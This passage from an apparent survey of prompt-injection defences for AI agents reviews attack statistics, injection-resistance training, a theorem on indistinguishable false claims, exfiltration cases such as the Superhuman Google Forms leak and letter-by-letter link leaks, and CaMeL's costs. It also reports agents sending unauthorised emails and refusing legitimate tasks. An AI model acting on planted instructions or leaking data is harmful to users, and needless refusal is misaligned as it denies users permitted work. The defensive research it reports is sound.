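| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | None added | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automatic review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None added | 19.03% |

The zeros are results for a model together with a classifier and a scanner that looks for injections in what the agent reads. The second row is more informative about training. With 720 attempts against each of the three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. This excellent result suggests that the trained models stopped nearly all of these attacks by themselves.

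However, the attackers developed their injections against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to any of the models in the table. Anthropic also notes that OpenAI had since released a new version of its review system, which might do better.

*163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, a collection from Simon Willison's blog, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and again none succeeded. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and its instructions forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to anything in an email, so we can't tell how much of its resistance came from training and how much from the instructions. A flat ban is also easier to apply than a judgement about which colleagues may have a password.

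Willison thinks AI labs' training has made prompt injection much harder. But he still would not deploy an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might get through.

### What a zero means

A simple calculation shows how much a run of failed attacks can rule out. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject values of p that would make the observed result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

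p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is called the rule of three. The upper bound depends on how many of the attempts really were independent.

| Test | What counts as independent | n | Upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode | Every attempt | 720 | 0.4% |
| Claude Code with auto mode | Only the scenarios | 72 | 4% |
| Email challenge | Every email | 6,000 | 0.05% |
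| Email challenge | Only the people | 2,000 | 0.15% |

If a model always reacts the same way to a given scenario, running the scenario ten times gives no more information than running it once, so the test contains only 72 independent results. The attack could then work in as many as 4% of similar scenarios. Real models vary somewhat from run to run, so the true rate lies between the two bounds.

The email challenge tested one assistant with one set of instructions. The results are good evidence of how well that assistant resists the emails those 2,000 people thought of, but they show much less about assistants with other tools, other secrets or looser rules.

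Even the lowest bound for Claude Code does not rule out a persistent attacker succeeding. If the success rate p were 0.4%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate may be far lower, but 720 failed attempts are too few to show that.

The rule gives no bound for attacks unlike those in the test, because it assumes that future attacks come from the same pool. In August 2026, less than three weeks after Anthropic published its results, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time. As Willison describes it, Claude Code unpacks an archive and then runs ordinary-looking code, which unexpectedly loads a malicious file from the archive. One reader pointed out that this is not prompt injection in the usual sense, because the model never follows an injected instruction.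 A test consisting of injections therefore could not have revealed it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* gives reason to expect the pool of attacks to change, because attackers who see one approach fail will look for another. Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public tests were often among the easiest to break. They write that a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

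Researchers have now retested some newer models in that way. The SecPO results come from the same attack method, and one of the earlier paper's authors confirmed that the new team had reproduced it correctly. Chen and colleagues report that their model was as secure as GPT-5.5, a much larger model with several defences of its own. Anthropic's coding tests also used an adaptive attacker, but Anthropic chose it. The Claude results in the Trajectory Labs test don't count as a retest because nobody adapted the attacks. Human attackers have also tried newer models. In the competition reported by Dziemian and colleagues, fewer than one in ten attempts succeeded against any model. These results are much better than the 96% attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, although the tests differ and none of the models stopped every attack.

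### Compared with training people

Security training has produced larger improvements in models than in people. Phishing training in San Diego reduced clicking by about an eighth. The researchers chose the ten emails in advance and did not adapt them, so the fairest comparison is with fixed attacks on models. Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on Qwen3.6-27B from 26.9% to 2.2%, a reduction of more than nine-tenths. SecPO reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks by almost nine-tenths. Successful attacks only halved in the most favourable workplace study, which had no control group.

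A click is only the start of an attack, while a successful attack in AgentDojo means that the agent used the tool the attacker chose. But the gap is too wide for this difference in measures to explain. Qwen3.6-27B trained for seven hours on about 19,000 examples, with attacks that had already been through as many as 240 attempts to improve them, whereas an employer gets a few minutes of each employee's attention a year.

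Nobody has tested whether trained employees can withstand 800 attempts tailored to each of them, and they would probably do badly. The adaptive tests therefore set a harsher standard for models than any phishing trial has set for people, but models may need it because attackers can practise on a copy of the model. Suppose an attacker could make 800 attempts at each of ten different tasks, and SecPO's 8.8% attack success rate applied to each task independently. The chance of at least one success would be about 60%, compared with practically 100% for Meta-SecAlign. SecPO is a real improvement, but few companies would accept a 60% chance if one success could empty a bank account.

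## What suspicion costs and why some deceptions cannot be detected

Injection-resistance training teaches a model to disregard instructions in outside content, but much office work consists of acting on outside content. Suppose an employee emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent handling refunds should pay if the claim is true and refuse if it is false. The email contains no hidden command, and its wording is the same in both cases.

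In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use this example to argue against the usual view of prompt injection as instructions hidden in data. An agent that ignores every claim of approval will never pay a refund because of a false one, but it will also refuse refunds that the department head did approve. They argue that an agent has to judge whether an action is appropriate in the circumstances, and that it will sometimes lack the information to do so.

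### Five questions about an action

The argument draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. The theory holds that who may have a piece of information depends on the setting as well as its content. Each setting has its own norms about how information should flow, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy. For example, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not tell the patient's employer.

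Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same test to an agent's actions. To judge a request, the agent needs to answer five questions.

1. Sender: who made the request?
2. Receiver: who will get the result?
3. Subject: whose data or interests does it affect?
4. Type of information: what data or action does it involve?
5. Terms of authorisation: under what authority, and on what conditions, may the agent act?

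In the refund example, only the answer to the fifth question is in doubt. An attacker needs the agent to accept just one false answer that would make the action appropriate if it were true. Text falsely attributed to the developer can supply a false answer about the sender, and a false claim of approval can supply one about the terms of authorisation. Even with all the right answers, the agent must still judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests, and an attacker can try to mislead it about that too.

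Agents can misjudge what they are authorised to do even when nobody is deceiving them. In 100 test scenarios, a colleague asked the agent for two things in one email thread. The user had authorised the first, such as creating a ticket, but not the second, writing to someone outside the company. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34 and GPT-5.2 in 65. When the user's instructions also said that outside communication needed approval, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped doing this, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%.

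### One clause in an email

For their main test of existing defences, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails, with the emails in each pair differing by a single clause. In one pair, Olivia Sanchez of the contracts department attaches a draft supplier agreement ready for sign-off. In one version, she adds that, under the company's contracting framework, "your email assistant has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails". In the other, she says only that an automated reply confirming receipt would be fine.

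The correct response depends on what the user has authorised the assistant to do. A user heading into meetings who asks for a summary of the legal emails has not authorised any replies, so the assistant should send nothing. A user who asks it to confirm receipt of finalised contracts wants a reply.

The researchers first tried two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, which score how much a text looks like an attack. They measured each detector by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random email with the false claim higher than a random email without it. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59.

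These detectors look for phrases such as "ignore all instructions", and the emails contained none. A detector trained on these pairs could probably learn to recognise claims of authorisation, but it would also flag the true ones, because it reads only the email, which does not show what the user has authorised.

The researchers then gave the emails to Llama 3.3 and to Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to prefer answers that ignore injections. The table shows how often each model sent a reply.

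| What the user asked for | Clause in the email | Llama 3.3 | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary only | Neutral | 49.8% | 85.1% |
| A summary only | False claim of authorisation | 54.0% | 88.2% |
| Replies | Neutral | 97.3% | 99.7% |
| Replies | False claim of authorisation | 97.7% | 99.8% |

When the user wanted only a summary, the trained model sent unauthorised replies far more often than the original. The false claim accounts for few of these replies. It raised the rate by 4.2 percentage points for Llama and 3.1 for Meta-SecAlign. Both models often replied to the neutral emails too, so their main failure was overlooking what the user had asked for.

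The developer's instructions may have contributed. They allowed the agent to send email when appropriate and told it to do so without showing the user a draft or asking first. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have suppressed only responses to typical injection phrases, or may have been designed for a simpler situation in which the agent should never act on outside content. They did not test either explanation.

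Training also made the model worse at reporting attacks. The researchers asked both models to summarise emails and raise an alert about anything suspicious, and gave them 4,300 injections written for a public challenge. Neither model sent an email for the attacker, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and Meta-SecAlign only 54.6%. A model that silently ignores an injection protects its own user, but it doesn't give the security team the kind of early warning that employees give when they report phishing.

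Llama 3.3 is an older open model, so its results are weak evidence about current commercial ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, did much better on the original emails, sending an unauthorised reply in only one of 150 scenarios. But when an automated attacker could revise its emails, it succeeded in 96.7% of those scenarios, and in 61.4% of cases its first email was enough. The best of these emails also worked on GPT-5.4 63.3% of the time and on Gemini 3 Pro 92.6% of the time, without further revision.

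The agent could send email but had no tool for checking claims against other records, so the 96.7% estimates how often an attacker can persuade an agent that cannot verify an email's contents. Developers have released better models since, though Mythos 5.1 still has some of this weakness.

### Side effects of training against injection

Some of the problems suspicion causes come from flaws in the training examples. The original SecAlign always placed the injection at the end of the text. Chen and colleagues found that this taught models to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent is often the user's own request. One model returned an empty answer when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment.

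Llama 3.3 completed 59.8% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks before any training and 15.5% after training with every injection at the end. Simply putting about half of the injections at the beginning raised its completion rate to 84.5%.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar damage in small, older models. When a prompt contained two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test, Mistral refused the second 2.3% of the time before SecAlign training and 89.6% afterwards. Adding one word common in attacks, such as "override", to a harmless request also made refusals more likely.

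A newer kind of failure affects agents that have to follow a legitimate instruction partway through a task. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to change a password without further help. The site sends a verification code to an inbox the agent can read. Before training, the model fetches the code and finishes the task, but after training it stops and asks the user for the code.

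Dhouib and colleagues trained their model on examples that included helpful instructions in tool results, teaching it to behave as the original model would have without the injection. Both their method and a later version of SecAlign cut the success rate of fixed attacks on a Gemma model to about 1%. The share of ordinary tasks the model completed fell by seven percentage points with SecAlign and by one with their method.

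OpenAI has tried to prevent over-refusal in a commercial model. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, warn that a model can learn a shortcut such as refusing whenever it sees a password. They therefore trained GPT-5-Mini partly on harmless requests that look forbidden, and counted a refusal as a failure. This training raised the model's average score for resisting conflicting instructions from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score on an outside test of over-refusal hardly changed, from 91% to 90%, though users' preference for its answers fell slightly.

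Other evidence favours Meta-SecAlign. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 tasks that an agent can finish only by following a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. One filter that discards suspected injections reduced GPT-4o's completion rate from 53% to zero. Meta-SecAlign completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 10% for the original Llama, and a fixed attack succeeded against it 9% of the time. The unauthorised replies in the paired-email test therefore do not show that training against injection always makes a model less useful or worse at judging context.

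### When true and false claims look the same

Better examples can remove a shortcut, but they cannot supply a fact that the agent has no way to learn. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove a short theorem about this. Suppose an agent could take the same action, such as paying the refund, in two situations. In the first, the department head approved it and paying is appropriate. In the second, an attacker made up the approval. Every check available to the agent gives the same result in both situations.

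Let p be the probability that the agent pays, given what it has observed. Since it has observed the same things in both situations, p has to be the same in both. The probability of paying the attacker is p, and the probability of refusing the genuine request is 1 − p, so

chance of a successful attack + chance of refusing a legitimate request = p + (1 − p) = 1.

At least one of the two chances must be 50% or more. This holds however intelligent the model is, and even if it decides at random. Training can lower p, but any drop in the chance that an attack succeeds raises the chance of refusing the genuine request by the same amount.

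The two chances matter equally only if attacks are as common as genuine requests. Suppose that 1,000 indistinguishable refund requests arrive and 20 of them (2%) are malicious.

| Chance that the agent pays | Successful attacks | Legitimate requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 490 |
| 10% | 2 | 882 |
| 0% | 0 | 980 |

Preventing one attack means refusing 49 legitimate requests. If each of those refusals costs $5 of somebody's time, preventing the attack costs $245. Refusing everything is then cheaper if an attack would lose the company more than $245, and paying everything is cheaper if it would lose less. A policy in between is never cheaper than both extremes, because the total cost changes at a constant rate as p changes. This resembles Herley's test for security advice, with the cost of refused work in place of the time users spend checking addresses.

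*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a situation close to the one in the theorem. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a consulting firm. In one pair, identical memos ask the agent to email a client's contact list to a named person, but a verified colleague wrote one and an unverified outsider wrote the other. Other pairs vary what the user has permission to do. The researchers tested ten models with and without labels that gave the source of each document and a list of permissions.

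| Information added | Unauthorised requests carried out | Authorised requests not completed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 39.1% | 99.0% |
| Source labels | 45.5% | 36.8% | 82.3% |
| List of permissions | 16.7% | 39.0% | 55.7% |
| Both | 14.5% | 37.1% | 51.6% |

Without labels, the two error rates add up to about 99%, close to the 100% the theorem requires. The one-point gap is random variation between runs. With labels, the models can tell the two scenarios apart, and the sum falls by nearly half.

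However, almost all of the improvement was in handling unauthorised requests. The models still failed to complete more than a third of the authorised ones, though they now had the information to recognise them. In an audit of 500 such failures, 22% were refusals on the grounds that the data was sensitive, such as personnel records, without reference to who was asking. Others had technical causes, such as running out of turns. The theorem does not make any of these failures unavoidable.

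The theorem also does not show how often indistinguishable situations occur, or that they occur in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. They expect such situations to become more common as agents grow more autonomous, because an attacker can invent endless contexts and each kind of check covers only some of them. The forecast is reasonable, but it does not follow from the proof.

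The paper's paired emails are not an example of the theorem, because an agent that accepts orders only from the user will always be right when the user has asked only for a summary. That rule fails in the refund case, where a third party can authorise the action.

### What checking can settle

A check lets the agent tell apart two situations that would otherwise look identical. If the agent can look up the department head's decision in the expenses system, a false claim about it in an email no longer matters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that their theorem would not apply to such a case if the agent had a trusted verifier.

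The newest models are good at using the evidence they find. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gave agents 100 pairs of office tasks in which the request is the same and only a company record shows whether it is authorised. The four strongest models, two versions each of GPT 6.2 and Gemini 4, handled 97% to 100% of the unauthorised requests correctly once they had seen that record. This figure covers only the runs in which a model checked the record, and the records were always truthful.

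GPT 6.2 Astra refused or deferred 31.8% of legitimate requests, and GPT 6.2 Sol 45.2%. In about 60% of their failures on authorised tasks, the models had never opened the record that would have shown whether the request was legitimate. In these cases, they could have been less suspicious without being less safe.

Looking up records to check a request can itself break the rules. A confidential bank record, for example, may be open only to someone who has already confirmed that the payment is in order. Gemini 4 Neon refused few legitimate requests, but in about a third of the unauthorised tasks it opened protected records before confirming that it was allowed to. In a separate set of 12 such tasks, the researchers added a short checklist of what to confirm, without giving the answers. All four models tested, including Neon, then handled at least 97% of the pairs correctly, compared with 31%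 to 86% without the checklist.

Past interactions can also help an agent work out what its user has authorised. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested scenarios in which a user delegated a type of task in general terms and a colleague then asked for something outside it. Sonnet 4.6 did what the colleague asked in 29.9% of scenarios when it had no history, and in 7.0% when it had seen earlier requests of the permitted kind. GPT-5.4 improved less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. But an attacker who can influence those earlier interactions can also change what the agent later treats as normal.

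People face the same limit. The researchers asked for false claims that "would fool a careful human reader", but did not test whether the claims fooled people. A clerk who reads in an email that the department head has approved a refund cannot tell from the sentence alone whether it is true. But the clerk can phone the department head, and the company can require that call, just as it can require a second person to confirm a large payment. An agent with no one to call and no records to consult is worse off than the clerk, even if it reads the email more carefully.

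### Staff who distrust every email

A developer who cannot add a check can still tell the agent to be cautious, but attackers can exploit caution too. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted false warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, in documents that agents read during legitimate work. The table shows the share of 51 tasks that an agent completed without the warning but failed with it.

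| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to put caution first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% | 86.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 41.2% |

Gemini completed 96% of the tasks without a false warning under either set of instructions. A company that tested the cautious instructions only on ordinary work would have seen no drawback, even though an attacker could have halted most of that work with one paragraph.

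Xiao then told the agents to check a warning against official records before stopping, and labelled each source by how far they could trust it. In a smaller set of 15 tasks with false warnings, Gemini's completion rate rose from 13% to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. When the attacker could also alter the official records, the agents stopped work in at least 93% of cases, because they had no way to distinguish the forged hold from a real one.

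Organisations create a similar problem when they tell staff to distrust every email. Jessica Barker asks how people in human resources can do their jobs without opening CVs, and there is no good answer if every CV is suspect. An accounts clerk who took the advice literally would stop paying suppliers. In practice, most employees ignore the advice when it gets in the way, which makes it weak but lets the company keep working.

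An agent is more likely to apply such an instruction every time, which makes the instruction more effective against attackers but also more burdensome for everyone else. A user whose agent keeps refusing legitimate tasks may find a way around the restriction, as employees did with unworkable password rules. The easiest way is often to tell the agent that it may do whatever the emails ask.

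## Limits built into the system around the model

Training lowers the chance that an attacker deceives an agent. A developer can also limit in advance the harm a deceived agent can do, for example by capping refunds. To estimate the harm an injection could do, David C suggests imagining that the attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. By that standard, an email assistant that can read, send and delete messages is as dangerous as a stranger who has logged in to the mailbox.

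### Sources, sinks and the lethal trifecta

OpenAI uses source-and-sink analysis, a method from traditional security engineering, to help decide where to put limits. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending a message or following a link. An attack needs both, so a developer can stop it at the sink without recognising the malicious text at the source.

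An agent can leak data just by following a link, because a web address can carry data. If an agent opens evil.com/?salary=62000, the request itself delivers the figure to whoever owns evil.com, even if the page is blank. Most attacks OpenAI sees against ChatGPT try to send secrets from a conversation to a third party, and in most known cases the model refuses. A check called Safe Url is meant to catch the rest by detecting when a request would transmit something the assistant learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

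*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things that together allow an attacker to steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An agent with no access to the user's files has nothing to leak, and an agent that reads only what the user wrote never reads the attacker's text. An agent with no outside connection might still collect passwords, but it could not send them to the attacker.

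The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent with a company credit card can waste money without leaking anything, so developers still need to look for other dangerous sinks.

Outward communication is usually the easiest of the three to restrict without making the agent much less useful, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, an optional setting available to personal ChatGPT accounts since June 2026, restricts it. Web browsing in this mode uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves the company's network, according to *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. The mode also turns some features off entirely.

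Willison likes that these restrictions do not depend on an AI's judgement. But he points out that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings cannot be robust against a determined attacker. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it to people at higher risk who will accept losing some functions. That may be a reasonable trade-off, but OpenAI chose a default that leaves users who have never heard of Lockdown Mode dependent on the model's training and on Safe Url.

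People who assemble their own agents have even less protection. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, lets a user combine tools from several suppliers, none of whom controls the whole combination. A single tool can also supply the whole trifecta. A tool for the code-hosting site GitHub could read reports that anyone could file, open private code and publish proposed changes. Willison tells users to avoid the trifecta themselves. This is sound advice for now, but it requires users to do the analysis that OpenAI's engineers do for ChatGPT, and usable-security researchers objected to this kind of burden.

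### When a permitted route leads out

Developers often restrict outward communication with a sandbox, a closed environment where code can reach only approved files and servers. OpenAI runs the small applications created by ChatGPT in a sandbox that detects unexpected communications and asks the user for consent. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that sandboxes in general do not prevent misuse of whatever they permit. If an agent is allowed to send email, an injection can make it email stolen data.

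A leak from the email assistant Superhuman AI, made public in January 2026, shows how data can get past a restriction through a route the system permits. PromptArmor, a security company, tested the attack itself and describes it in *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*.

1. The attacker sends the user an email containing instructions to the assistant. The user does not have to open it.
2. The user asks for a summary of recent mail, so the assistant reads the attacker's email along with the others.
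3. Following the instructions, the assistant copies the other emails into a web address that submits a Google Form, and includes that address in its reply as if it were the address of an image.
4. The user's browser tries to load the image. This submits the form, and the attacker reads the emails among its responses.

Superhuman tried to prevent the last step with a content security policy, which is a list of sites that a page may contact. But the list included docs.google.com, which also hosts Google Forms. PromptArmor obtained parts of more than 40 emails with a single reply from the assistant.

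Willison (2026) calls this rule the root cause. The injection fooled the model, but training the model to refuse it would have left the same route open to any later injection that worked. PromptArmor reported the problem on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features on Monday and released its first patch on Tuesday.

Other companies can make the same mistake. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes an attack on an OpenAI product that also used an image to submit emails to a Google Form. PromptArmor reported it in April 2026, three months after publishing the Superhuman attack, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

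Anthropic used a stricter rule for web_fetch, the tool that Claude uses to open web pages. Willison (2025) found that Claude could not open an address it had constructed itself, so an injection could not leak a secret by having Claude write it into an address. The address had to come from the user, from Claude's search tool (Willison, 2026) or from a link on a page Claude had already opened. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how to exploit those links. His page contained a link for each letter and instructions to find the user's profile by navigating letter by letter. The links Claude followed spelled out the user's name, home city and employer.

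The rule stopped Claude from writing a message into an address, but Claude could still send one by choosing which addresses to visit. Each choice among 26 links reveals one letter, so six choices can spell any of about 309 million six-letter strings. Anthropic told Paul that it had already found the problem internally. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic has fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links on the pages it fetches.

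Such leaks are hard to eliminate. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, so that an attacker cannot reuse one address for each letter. The post says some data would still leak, since an attacker could, for example, provide a new set of addresses for each position in the name.

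Rules in ordinary software have gaps, and an attacker who finds one may be able to exploit it reliably. But engineers can usually find and fix the faulty rule, and the fix then works against every injection that uses that route, however persuasive its wording.

### Privileges that depend on who wrote the text

David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger use its internal tools, so it should not let an agent use them while reading the stranger's email. The rule came out of a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

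This rule would have stopped the email about restructuring materials that fooled ChatGPT in half of tests. The sender had no right to look up employee records, so the agent would have lost access to them on reading the email, even if the email fooled it. An agent could still do useful work under this rule. When answering a customer, for example, it could look up that customer's order but nobody else's.

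The rule is harder to apply when a text has several authors. If a colleague forwards a stranger's email, the agent should have only the stranger's privileges, but software that checks only the sender's address will give it the colleague's. The rule also prevents some ordinary work. An agent that has read a supplier's invoice cannot pay it, because the supplier has no right to make payments from the company's account. For the system to pay the invoice, the developer has to separate the part that reads it from the part that decides what to do.

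### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich designed such a system, CaMeL, described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL develops Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models. A privileged model plans the work without ever reading outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through the paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name. CaMeL handles the request as follows.

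1. The privileged model sees only the request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and sends it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs a fact from the notes, the interpreter passes them to the quarantined model. That model returns a value, such as an email address, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model.
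4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks whether a policy allows that tool to use those values.

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes to say that any AI reading them must email the whole drive to an outside address. This has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. But the attacker could instead write that Bob's address is bob@evil.com. The quarantined model would extract that address, and the program would send the document to it without any change to its steps. Willison's original design had this flaw.

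CaMeL's remedy is to label every value with where it came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Since the address came from the notes, it is untrusted, and a policy can forbid sending documents to untrusted addresses unless the user already knows them or approves. If the attacker instead leaves Bob's address alone and changes the document's name to that of the salary file, a policy can refuse because Bob may not read that file. However, if the attacker substitutes another document that Bob may read, CaMeL will send it.

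The fixed plan stops many attacks without help from labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) examines the banking section of the AgentDojo benchmark, which has 144 combinations of a user's task and an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. For example, an injection that tries to send money fails if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. Labels matter for the other 47 combinations.

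Nothing in the notes can add a step to the program, however carefully an attacker rewrites them. In this respect the design resembles a parameterised query. Unlike a low attack success rate, this protection does not depend on which attacks a test included.

The plan protects the user only if it is specific. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the model wrote a program that could carry out whichever action the file named, and two attacks succeeded.

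Several agents working together can also undo the separation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a user asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, a workplace chat service. One agent read the database, another sent messages, and a third coordinated them. All three used CaMeL, without any policies on labelled data. An instruction hidden in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

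Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by making agents send each other instructions and data separately. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, static attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with the revised version.

### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's developers originally reported that it completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to Tallam and Miller. Garby and colleagues note that only two injections succeeded in that evaluation. In one, a user asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, which the developers did not consider an attack CaMeL was meant to stop. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark counted this as a successful attack.

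Later tests confirmed that few attacks succeed but found that CaMeL completed fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, which lets the agent keep choosing its next step as it works, completed 59. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences with 15 open models, most of them small, using 13,935 attacks against each defence. The table also shows what each defence relies on the agent's own model to write.

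| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | Map of planned actions | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | Plan and permitted values | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | Program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | Plan, but no security rules | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

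A low number of successful attacks can be misleading, because an agent that does nothing cannot cause harm. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined 5,581 cases in which CaMeL stopped an attack but also failed the user's task. In 4,706 of them, the agent had used at most two tools before it stopped and wrote a message. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one model failed to produce a working program 68% of the time.

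Better models should reduce this loss in task completion. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered task completion on an industrial benchmark by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance, because the privileged model writes its program before seeing any results. They consider this a small task that a developer does once for each set of tools.

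However, they ran CaMeL without policies, so the 13.4 points measure only the loss from using a fixed plan. Policies can cause a larger loss. When Garby and colleagues turned them on, CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks, about half as many as without them. A more capable model will not be able to complete tasks that the policies forbid.

The strongest models also benefited less from CaMeL on this benchmark. Without it, none of the 949 fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed more often. For a company using such a model, the main benefit of CaMeL is protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet. Whether that protection is worth a loss of 13 points or more depends on how much harm one successful attack could do.

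CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. It used about 3.3 times as many tokens in tests by Xu and colleagues, and about 2.8 times as many for the median AgentDojo task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). For agents that operate a computer's screen, figures in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) imply a factor of 1.9. Tallam and Miller estimate that the quarantined model could take more than ten seconds to read ten emails, which is too slow for a customer waiting in a chat. But the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine, so the privileged model's supplier never sees the emails.

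### Who writes the policies

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain the policies that determine which values each tool may use. This makes Willison nervous, who still hasn't fully mastered the permission settings of Amazon's cloud services after two decades of working on application security. Tallam and Miller expect a large organisation with hundreds of tools to end up with duplicated and inconsistent policies that nobody reviews as a whole.

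The results in the table are discouraging for the obvious shortcut of letting the model write the policies. Progent has the agent's model list the permissions a task needs. These lists were both too loose and too strict. They let 676 attacks through and, depending on the model, blocked 25% to 77% of the changes that agents tried to make while under attack. Larger models in the same family did not write safer lists and were more likely to follow the injections, so with Qwen3 the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest. Xu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may do better.

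Their own system, CapLite, gets its rules from the tools' descriptions. Ordinary software sorts the tools into those that only read and those that change something, mainly by looking for verbs such as "get" and "send". Any recipient, amount or account used in a change must appear in the user's request. CapLite needs no separate policy for each task, and it let no attacks through. But it would have to ask the user before sending Bob the document, because his address is only in the notes.

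Rules about a single action also cannot express every policy an organisation might want. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a security team whose agent must not disconnect a computer without approval. CaMeL checks policies when the agent is about to use a tool, so a plan with no approval step might fail only after a long investigation. Their extension to CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs and, if it breaks a policy, sends it back to the privileged model for repair. It can also enforce rules about what must happen eventually, such as resolving every open incident.

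### Agents built for narrower jobs

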